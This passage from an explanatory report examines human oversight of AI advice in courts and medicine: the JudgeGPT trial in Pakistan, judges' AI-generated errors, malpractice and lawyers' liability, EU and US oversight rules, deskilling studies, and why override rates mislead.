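A judge who overrides a risk score could record whether the disagreement is about the risk or about what to do given the risk. A court can later compare the judge's claims about risk with what released defendants did. Outcome data can't show who was right in a disagreement about values, so the judge needs to give reasons that the parties can challenge.

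### JudgeGPT in Pakistani courts

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment with an LLM for judges. It took place in Pakistan, where trial courts have a large backlog and fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. The researchers helped build JudgeGPT, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and cites the passages it uses. They randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups.

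| Group | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and training in how to use it | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| The general course only | 182 | – | – |

The specific training consisted of six 90-minute lectures with practical assignments. It taught judges to check the AI's sources and warned them that it was especially likely to invent answers to open legal questions (those not tied to a particular law or precedent). Judges who took this training used JudgeGPT more for editing and summarising, and less for such questions, than judges who took the general course. Training can therefore change which tasks people give an AI, and this may be easier than teaching them to spot its errors.

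Courts where more judges had JudgeGPT and the specific training also resolved more cases. In the median district, where about a fifth of judges had both, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%.

This estimate is less certain than the size of the experiment suggests. Court records don't include each judge's output, so the researchers compared districts by the share of judges trained in early 2024. They had only one year of results after the training. If the other judges in a district worked as before, those with JudgeGPT must have resolved about 30% more cases each, a remarkable gain from a tool they opened about once or twice a week. Judges chose whether to take part, so districts with more volunteers may have been improving for other reasons, although the researchers found little sign of this in earlier years.

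The appeal rate fell by about 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases, less than 1% of the usual rate. A large increase would have suggested that judges were rushing, so this is mildly reassuring. But people appeal when they can afford to and think they might win, and many wrong decisions go unchallenged.

Suppose JudgeGPT caused ten more wrong decisions per 1,000 cases, and the losing side appealed one in ten of them. That would add one appeal per 1,000 cases among judges who used the tool. In a district where only a fifth of judges had it, the overall rate would rise by 0.2 per 1,000, hardly more than the change the researchers measured. A serious decline in quality could therefore have little visible effect on appeal rates. Reversals would be more informative, but they will take years and still cover only appealed cases.

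The researchers also had a GPT model compare judgments each judge wrote before and after the training. It rated the later one higher about 59% of the time for judges with JudgeGPT and the specific training, and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model about as often as with each other. This suggests the writing didn't get worse, though a well-written judgment can still reach the wrong result.

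In about a fifth of all prompts, judges asked JudgeGPT for something close to judging, such as assessing what the right decision was or writing an order with little input from the judge. The experiment doesn't show how carefully judges checked those answers.

### Judges' own AI errors

Judges have made the same mistakes that courts sanction lawyers for. In July 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a decision in a securities case after the defendants' lawyers pointed out false quotations. Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an order pausing a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the order misquoted the law and named people who had nothing to do with the case. Wingate replaced the order with a backdated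 version, removed the original from the public docket and called the errors "clerical".

Both judges later admitted that their staff had used AI. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit AI Use After Rulings Are Flagged* (2025) reports that Neals's intern had used ChatGPT for research and Wingate's law clerk had used Perplexity. In the Mississippi case, an appeals court threw out Wingate's injunction against the law in October 2026 and gave the case to another judge, according to Robinson's *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (2026).

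In both cases, the parties' lawyers noticed the errors after the judge had ruled. A party without a lawyer might not have noticed them. A judge's mistake can do more immediate harm than a lawyer's, because an order takes effect while a brief is only a request to the court.

### Which tasks courts let judges delegate

Federal courts have given judges a lot of freedom in using AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* describes interim guidance from July 2025 that allows judges and staff to use and experiment with AI, and suggests they consider whether to disclose their use of it. Neals and Wingate then adopted quite different rules for their own staff.

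Neals banned clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions or orders, and added several levels of review. The review is probably more useful than the ban, because a ban works only if people obey it, and FedScoop quotes Neals as saying that the intern had already broken chambers policy.

Wingate now requires a second person to review every draft, with a printed copy of each cited case attached. This should expose invented cases and make quotations easy to check. It wouldn't catch a draft that names people who aren't in the case being decided, because a reviewer has to compare the draft with the court's own file to find them.

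Pakistan's Supreme Court allows judges to use JudgeGPT but says they must verify its references and keep human oversight. Verification and oversight take more work for some tasks than others, and the amount of work is a better basis for deciding what to delegate than a single rule for all uses of AI.

| Task | What the judge has to check |
|---|---|
| Editing the judge's own text | Whether any change altered the meaning |
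| Summarising the file | The evidence itself, including what the summary left out |
| Finding authorities | The cases cited, and any adverse ones missing |
| Drafting an order the judge has already decided | Every fact, citation and reason |
| Proposing the outcome | The whole case, as if no proposal existed |

Summarising is riskier than the JudgeGPT training implied when it encouraged it as a low-risk use. It does avoid many invented citations, but if a summary omits the one witness who supports the defendant, nothing in it will prompt the judge to look for that witness. A judge can safely use a summary to navigate a long file, but should still read the evidence on any point that could decide the case.

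## Answering for the decision under professional rules and liability law

A doctor or lawyer who makes a mistake may have to pay damages or face professional discipline, and using AI doesn't usually transfer that responsibility to anyone else. Even a careful professional will sometimes follow wrong AI advice or reject correct advice, so courts need a way to distinguish negligence from reasonable decisions that turned out badly.

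### The standard of care for doctors

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused an injury. The *standard of care* is the level of care that the duty requires. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) explains that American courts traditionally compared a doctor's conduct with what other doctors customarily do. Some courts now ask what a reasonable physician would have done. Under either test, a doctor who rejects correct AI advice isn't necessarily negligent, but following incorrect advice is no excuse if the doctor should have noticed the error.

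| | AI was wrong | AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor followed it** | The doctor answers if a reasonable doctor would have caught the error. *Untested: how much checking is reasonable, and when the vendor shares the blame* | Usually no claim |
| **Doctor overrode it** | Usually no claim | The doctor answers if the override was unreasonable. *Untested: how far an ignored AI flag counts as evidence of negligence* |

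American hospitals may share liability with doctors depending on the facts, while vendors have had limited exposure, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful death case over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left the final medical decisions to doctors.

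This may change as AI acts more independently. Tanner (2026) reports in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* that Utah was considering shared liability and that Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has bought malpractice insurance.

### Experiments with mock jurors

Few courts have ruled on these questions, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Tobia and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2020 with 2,000 US adults. They later excluded about a third, mostly for failing comprehension checks. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new groups in the United States and Germany in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. German courts usually rely on a medical expert they appoint, so the study also included German physicians.

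In both studies, an AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a nonstandard one for a woman with ovarian cancer. The doctor accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Comparing ratings for the same dose shows how much the AI's agreement helped the doctor.

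| Average rating | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US public, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | about 6.1 | 5.31 |

In 2020, Americans rated a doctor 1.2 points higher when the doctor's decision matched the AI's advice, whichever dose the doctor gave, but only 0.7 points higher when the doctor gave the standard dose. These results suggest that legal scholars exaggerated the risk that liability would stop doctors from following unusual but good AI advice.

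Tacconelli and colleagues present their American results as a successful replication. The pattern recurred, but the AI's agreement had an effect of only 0.4 points, a third of the earlier effect. The wording of the question had changed slightly, so the smaller effect doesn't prove that the public had become less impressed by AI. Among the German physicians, the AI's agreement clearly helped only the doctor who gave the nonstandard dose.

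Radiologists face a different problem when they miss something the AI caught. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a sign of lung disease. Some participants read that no AI was involved, some that the AI had also missed the abnormality, and some that the AI had flagged it.

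| Brain bleed case | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| AI flagged the bleed | 73% |

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes the lung case as a missed cancer. When the AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient. A correct AI flag therefore seems to hurt a radiologist's defence much more than a mistaken all-clear helps it.

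Some extra blame is reasonable, because a flag is evidence that a radiologist should take seriously. But the jurors knew that this flag was right. In the earlier screening example, 99 of the AI's 108 flags were false, and a juror who hears about only one of the nine correct ones will find the override hard to understand. Defence lawyers therefore have good reason to tell the jury how often the AI's flags are wrong.

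The order in which a radiologist reads a scan and sees the AI's result also affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had dismissed an AI's correct flag of a brain bleed. Of the participants told that the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already visible, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) of those told that the radiologist had read it alone first and then again with the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* says jurors were "almost 50% more likely" to side against the radiologist after a single read, but the increase calculated from these counts is 41%.

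The two-read version changed both the number of readings and their order, so it isn't clear which change influenced the jurors. None of these experiments had participants deliberate as a jury after hearing experts from both sides. Most malpractice claims also settle without a trial, although lawyers negotiate settlements with a jury's likely verdict in mind.

### Pressure to defer or order more tests

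If disagreeing with an AI increases a doctor's legal risk, the doctor may do what is legally safest instead of what is best for the patient. Toro-Tobon gives the example of a thyroid nodule that an endocrinologist judges to be a harmless cyst but an AI flags as probably cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to a needless biopsy, but overriding it means justifying the decision in writing and risking a lawsuit if the AI is right.

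This could change a decision by lowering the doctor's action threshold. The threshold was 20% in the earlier example, where the harm was 1 and the benefit was 4. Suppose the doctor's fear of being sued for not treating a sick patient adds another 6 to the benefit of treating. The doctor's own threshold is then 1 ÷ (1 + 4 + 6), or 9.1%. The doctor would now treat a patient with a 9.5% probability of disease, whom the AI had flagged and the clinician had cleared, even though treatment at that probability does more harm than good on average.

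Some pressure to take flags seriously could help, since clinicians often reject correct advice. But the risk of a lawsuit pushes doctors mainly toward acting on flags, because a patient whose doctor ignores a correct flag may sue, while one whose doctor orders an unnecessary scan because of a false flag usually won't. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers behind the radiology experiments, told Penn State that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of the extra tests, and everyone bears the cost.

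There is little direct evidence on how much this fear changes what doctors do. Physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) described consulting other specialists before prescribing, partly to protect themselves, but the study included only ten physicians. In *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, British radiologists worried about liability before their hospital introduced an AI tool for chest X-rays. Some were wary of disagreeing with the tool at first but soon became comfortable overriding it. American radiologists face a different legal system and may not become comfortable as easily.

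A hospital could reduce the legal risk by having radiologists read every scan before seeing the AI's output. That would take longer and, judging by Everett and colleagues' trial, might not improve the final decisions. A hospital that did this mainly to impress jurors would also be practising defensive medicine.

### Lawyers' duties to the court and the client

A lawyer answers to the court for what they file and to the client for the quality of their work. A client who sues usually has to show that a competent lawyer would have got a better result, which is hard to prove when the legal question had no settled answer.

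| | AI was wrong | AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawyer followed it** | The lawyer answers to the court for a false filing, and to the client if carelessness caused a loss. *Untested: whether the vendor shares the cost* | Usually nothing to answer for |
| **Lawyer rejected it** | Usually nothing to answer for | The lawyer must still disclose certain adverse cases. *Untested: whether a client can win damages because the lawyer ignored a good AI suggestion* |

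Formal Opinion 512 (2024), from the American Bar Association's ethics committee, explains how the association's model rules apply to generative AI. The opinion isn't binding, but most states base their own rules on the same models. Three of the duties it covers matter most here:

- **Competence.** Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the tool can and can't do. How much of its output they must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool's contract summaries against a sample of the contracts may not need to reread every contract.
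- **Candour.** Lawyers may not make false statements of law or fact to a court, and they must correct any they have made. They must also disclose directly adverse decisions that they know of from the controlling jurisdiction, if the other side hasn't.
- **Supervision.** Managers must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make sure that the lawyers and other staff under them have the training to follow the rules.

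The opinion allows lawyers to check only a sample of AI output, which suits a large set of contracts but not the citations in a brief. A lawyer can also breach the duty of candour by rejecting correct advice. If an AI memo identifies a binding decision against the client, a lawyer who has read the decision can't leave it out just because the rest of the memo was poor.

The opinion also suggests that lawyers may eventually have to use AI to do some tasks competently. If courts agree, a lawyer could be negligent for not consulting an AI tool.

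The leading English ruling is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which the High Court heard two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a housing claim. She denied using AI, but the court thought she had either used it without checking its output or included false citations deliberately. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his own client, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited in the case did not exist.

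The court held that anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, so the solicitor couldn't blame the client. The judges referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators and warned that penalties could include contempt proceedings. They also told the heads of barristers' chambers and law firms to take practical steps, because guidance alone had not been enough.

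Some courts have added rules about citations. UNC Law Library reports that in May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court began requiring filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Such a rule may add little to existing law, since under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules a lawyer's signature already certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal arguments have a proper basis. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered requiring a special certificate about AI but decided against it in 2024.

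A specific certificate might still prompt a hurried lawyer to open the cases, and it weakens their excuse if they don't. But a lawyer who signs a brief without reading it can do the same with a certificate, so courts will still need to check the cases.

### What regulators require of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also describes automation bias as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

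The EU AI Act's high-risk category covers many medical AI systems, as well as systems that help judges research or apply the law. It doesn't generally cover research tools for lawyers in private practice. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, including those in the courts, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

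Making overseers aware of automation bias is a modest requirement. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial still accepted serious errors after 20 hours of AI training. A hospital would learn more by testing whether its staff catch errors in practice.

Human oversight can weaken patients' rights. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) explains that EU data protection law gives people safeguards, including a right to information about the logic used, when a decision is "based solely on automated processing". A doctor's sign-off may take a decision outside that rule, even if the doctor simply deferred to the AI. The AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation for some high-risk decisions.

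In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as medical devices. Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians is exempt if it meets four conditions. One is that it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, so most image-reading software isn't exempt. Another is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

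In its 2022 guidance on this exemption, the FDA warned that automation bias was more likely when software gave a single answer instead of a list, or when a clinician had little time. The agency relaxed its position in January 2026, saying it didn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

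In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, radiologists accepted more wrong diagnoses from a list than from a single answer. This result gives some support for this change, although the trial used scans, which the exemption doesn't cover.

Some American states reserve certain decisions for people. Since 2025, California has required that a licensed physician or another qualified professional make any health plan decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Arizona's rule, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial made on those grounds and use independent judgment. In 2025, Illinois barred AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care, but licensed therapists may use it for support tasks such as keeping records.

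### Whether a human reviewer has any control

These rules assume that a human reviewer can change the result. Critics object that naming a reviewer may only give everyone else someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, because they absorb the blame for a failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

A person who reviews software's decisions may have little control over them. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after software marked them for denial, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, but if the figures are right, the doctors signed the denials without doing anything a patient would recognise as a medical review.

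Jurors also seem to shift blame easily from AI to people. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 mock jurors divided the blame for two incidents among the victim, the organisation deploying an AI, its user and the AI itself. A third of them assigned some blame to the AI. When told that an AI can't legally be at fault, those jurors often moved that share to the user and even the victim. If jurors in a US trial did the same, they could make a doctor pay for a fault they first attributed to the software.

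The best reply to the critics is that responsibility gives somebody a reason to check. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission with an automated aid. Accountability for speed or other parts of the task didn't have this benefit. A hospital that holds its radiologists responsible for accuracy but rewards them for speed may therefore lose much of the benefit.

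Holding reviewers responsible can't prevent errors that they have no time or means to find. A lawyer can look up every case cited in a brief, so it makes sense to hold the lawyer responsible for an invented one. It makes much less sense to blame a doctor for following a bad recommendation when the software failed to load laboratory results that the doctor couldn't see either.

The AMA uses a similar argument to ask for legal protection for physicians. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's view that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against harm from AI when they don't control much of its development and use. The AMA wants vendors to carry enough insurance and disclose how well their products perform. It also wants hospitals and other organisations to answer for harmful errors by tools they require physicians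 to use. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA's framework targets indemnification clauses in contracts, which decide who covers whose legal losses.

It is sensible to hold a hospital liable when it requires doctors to use a tool and gives them no time to check it, because the hospital can change both the requirement and the time allowed. But the AMA also wants to protect physicians from liability whenever they use a tool as intended and it injures a patient. If "as intended" includes accepting a flag without looking at the scan, that protection would give physicians less reason to look. If physicians insist on having the final say, they can't reasonably avoid responsibility for errors they could easily have caught.

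### What to record

A record made at the time can show that the professional considered the AI's output and had a reason for the decision. MDLinx's *AI and malpractice risk* lists questions that may come up in a malpractice case, including whether the clinician considered the AI's input, why they overrode it, and whether they documented their reasoning. The invented examples below show what a useful record might contain.

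| What to record | Doctor who overrides a flag | Lawyer who rejects a suggested case |
|---|---|---|
| Own view before seeing the AI's | No bleed, 9:10 a.m. | The two-year deadline applies |
| The AI's output and version | Possible bleed on the left side, software version 4.2 | A 2019 decision allows three years, memo of 6 May |
| What the person checked | Same area on the March scan | The full judgment and later decisions |
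| Reason for the decision | The bright spot is an old calcium deposit, also visible in March | A higher court overruled the decision on this point in 2024 |
| What would change it | New symptoms, which would need a repeat scan | A new ruling before the filing date |

The reason is the most important part of the record. Another radiologist can check a reason like the calcium deposit on the March scan, but "clinical judgment" or "AI incorrect" would fit any override. An acceptance needs an equally specific reason, such as "bleed also visible on the next two slices," because "agree with AI" doesn't show that anybody checked.

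Some doctors fear that a written override will help the patient's lawyer, since it proves that the doctor saw the flag. One of the ten physicians in the interview study worried about how recording either an acceptance or a rejection might affect their liability. But many systems log what they display, so a doctor who gives no reason may leave the jury with the flag and no explanation for ignoring it. The mock-juror experiments didn't test whether a written reason reduces blame.

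Writing a full entry for every case would take too long and encourage people to paste stock phrases. Software can automatically save the AI's output and version, with timestamps. The professional then needs to write a reason only when they override the AI, change their own answer because of it, or accept advice that could cause serious harm if wrong.

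## Keeping skills and auditing overrides

A doctor or lawyer can correct an AI's mistake only if they can reach the right answer without it, or at least notice that the AI's answer is wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the AI was wrong on 100, and the doctor working alone was right on 80 of those. If the doctor's unaided accuracy fell from 80% to 60%, and the doctor's errors stayed unrelated to the AI's, the doctor would be right on only 60 of the 100 and would wrongly disagree with the AI 360 times instead of 180. The doctor would then be right in 14% of disagreements, down from 31%, and would have much less reason to override the AI.

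### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

*Deskilling* means losing an ability by relying on a tool to do the work instead. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* distinguishes it from *never-skilling*, in which trainees who use AI from the start fail to build the ability. Researchers have to follow experienced people over time to detect deskilling, while detecting never-skilling requires comparing people who trained with AI to people who trained without it.

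Cline argues in *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?* that junior lawyers are at particular risk because reviewing a draft takes the expertise that writing drafts builds. A supervisor reading AI-assisted work may not notice that its author has learned little, since GPT-4 helped the weakest law students most in the trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz. Experienced professionals may also lose skills without practice. Cline cites a study of airline pilots whose manual flying depended on how recently they had flown by hand, not on their total career hours.

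Experiments outside medicine and law give some support to the worry about trainees. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes one in which high-school students with unrestricted AI help did better on mathematics practice problems but, once the help was removed, did worse than students who had never had AI. A version that gave more structured help largely avoided this harm. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that, in a study of 52 novice software engineers, those with AI understood the code less well and were worse at finding bugs, especially if they used the AI passively.

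### Colonoscopy in Poland before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI tool draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like an adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies behind them, at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. After its introduction, the date of the examination determined whether the tool was on, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before with those from the three months after.

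| | Before AI, unaided | After AI arrived, unaided | After AI arrived, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 | – |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 | – |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If AI caused the fall, its effect was large and quick.

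But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI arrived to 1,382 after. The endoscopists may have been seeing patients with fewer adenomas or working faster, but the study had no data on how long each inspection took. The detection rate with the AI on was also lower than the rate before the AI arrived, which would fit patients having fewer adenomas, though the difference could be due to chance.

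The fall was also concentrated among the five female endoscopists, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference that could be chance. People with unusually high results in one period tend to have more ordinary ones in the next, whether or not their skills have changed.

Margondai and colleagues add that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. These results are weaker evidence against a loss of skill than they seem. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell by about 20%, about as much proportionally as the main measure, but with more statistical noise. Advanced adenomas didn't fall at all, but they were so rare that the study could have missed a drop of nearly half.

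*Brainrot* mentions the random assignment and treats the study as showing that AI reduced the physicians' abilities, but the assignment only determined which of the later examinations used AI. No group of endoscopists carried on without the tool, so nobody knows whether detection would have fallen without it.

In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest instead that people who use a reliable tool practise one part of the job less and shift their attention to others, such as inspecting the bowel more completely. They see this as dangerous only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

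### Later studies of colonoscopy

The closest later test found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

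| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced group's gain while using AI was statistically significant. After the AI was removed, the experienced group's odds of detection could plausibly have changed by anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The Polish estimate was a 31% fall, so a lasting loss that large looks unlikely in Norway.

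Both results could be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once people work without AI again. The AI also didn't help the experienced Norwegians while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. Among the inexperienced endoscopists, ordinary learning over about a year and a half could have hidden some harm.

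A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), also found no decline in detection when endoscopists worked without AI. Okumura and colleagues put AI in half of one centre's examination rooms for three years and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies. Endoscopists who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand improved, but they might have done so over three years anyway.

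In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East note that the Japanese endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it. They suspect the boxes distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged 20 millimetres across, so the two groups of patients probably differed in some unmeasured way. The dispute is about performance with the AI on, but it gives hospitals good reason to count serious findings separately when they check their doctors' skills.

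Some evidence suggests that AI can even help trainees acquire the skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists trained with AI and three trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, and inspected the bowel for about a minute longer. Although the study covered 6,000 patients, each group had only three endoscopists, so having three naturally careful people in one group could explain the whole difference.

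*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct clinical evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Given the later results, deskilling from AI is a reasonable worry but has not been established.

### The Minnesota trial

The main evidence from law is a randomised trial at the University of Minnesota. Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz published it in April 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*. About 100 second- and third-year law students worked on an unfamiliar problem about restrictions that stay with personal property when its owner changes. Half could use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first task. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* gives the rules for each stage.

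| Task | Time limit | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the legal rule from five sources | 75 minutes | Gemini | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without notes | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Apply the rule to a client's situation, with the first memo to hand | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Gemini | Gemini |

Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that students who used AI wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better than the other group's, and finished sooner. They did no worse on multiple-choice questions testing their understanding of the law, and they wrote better memos on the client's situation without AI. The researchers had expected them to do worse once they lost AI, because they would have thought less about the sources.

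In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz says AI clearly helped students understand the law and that this understanding carried over to the second memo. His evidence is that the advantage disappears after adjusting for the quality of the first memo. But students had their first memos in front of them while writing the second, so the AI group had better notes, and the adjustment can't separate better notes from better understanding. The multiple-choice test allowed no notes, so it is stronger evidence of what students had learned, and its reported result is only that AI did no harm.

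On the last task, students with weak memos often improved them with AI, while students with strong ones often made them slightly worse. Schwarcz speculates that tired students with 20 minutes left let the AI blur precise wording. That is plausible, and a good reason not to hand a careful draft to an AI just before a deadline. But no group revised without AI, so the drop may partly reflect luck in the grading. Memos that scored high partly through luck would tend to score lower after revision even if the AI had changed nothing important.

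The trial can't settle whether AI causes long-term deskilling, because skills fade over months without practice and the session lasted about three hours. It also measured how well students grasped one rule, not whether they could still work out an unfamiliar area of law alone after years of starting from AI summaries. Schwarcz considers that ability the main thing he teaches, and says there are still no data on how AI affects it. The students also had at least a year of legal training and had been told to read the sources and check Gemini's answer against them, steps that a junior associate with six memos due may skip.

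Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define what a longer trial would have to measure. Their *skilling effect* is:

average result without AI after a period of using it − average result of people who never used it

A negative number means deskilling. To estimate this number, they propose randomly assigning some professionals to use AI throughout, some never to use it, and others to start or stop at different times. The Polish study had no group that never used AI, and participants in the Minnesota trial didn't use it for long. Such gaps are common. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed examined how people's behaviour changes with continued use.

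### The trouble with override rates

A hospital needs to check its own staff before that research is done. The easiest figure to collect is how often staff override the AI, but as in the earlier screening example, it doesn't show whether the overrides were right.

Suppose an AI is right in 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and staff override it 100 times. If 40 of those overrides correct an error, the other 60 replace a right answer with a wrong one. The number of right answers is:

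950 + 40 − 60 = 930

The overrides made the results worse than if staff had followed the AI every time. The AI made only 50 errors, so even if staff had corrected all of them, the other 50 of their 100 overrides would have changed right answers to wrong ones, and the results would have been no better than the AI's.

This counts every mistake as equally bad. If the 40 corrected errors were missed cancers and the 60 new ones were needless recalls, the overrides were probably worthwhile, because they would do more good than harm as long as a missed cancer was more than one and a half times as bad as a needless recall.

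A low override rate isn't necessarily better. Suppose clinicians working alone would be right in 800 of the same cases, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. Then only the clinician is initially right in 40 cases, and only the AI is in 190. Two departments could each reach 930 right answers in opposite ways.

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 20 |
| Kept own right answer when the AI was wrong (RSR) | 40 of 40 (100%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
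| Switched to the AI's right answer (RAIR) | 130 of 190 (68%) | 170 of 190 (89%) |
| Right answers | 930 | 930 |

Staff in department A catch every AI error they could be expected to catch, but they reject too much good advice. Those in department B catch none, so their review is useless. A warning about automation bias might help department B, but it would probably make department A worse.

### What to measure instead

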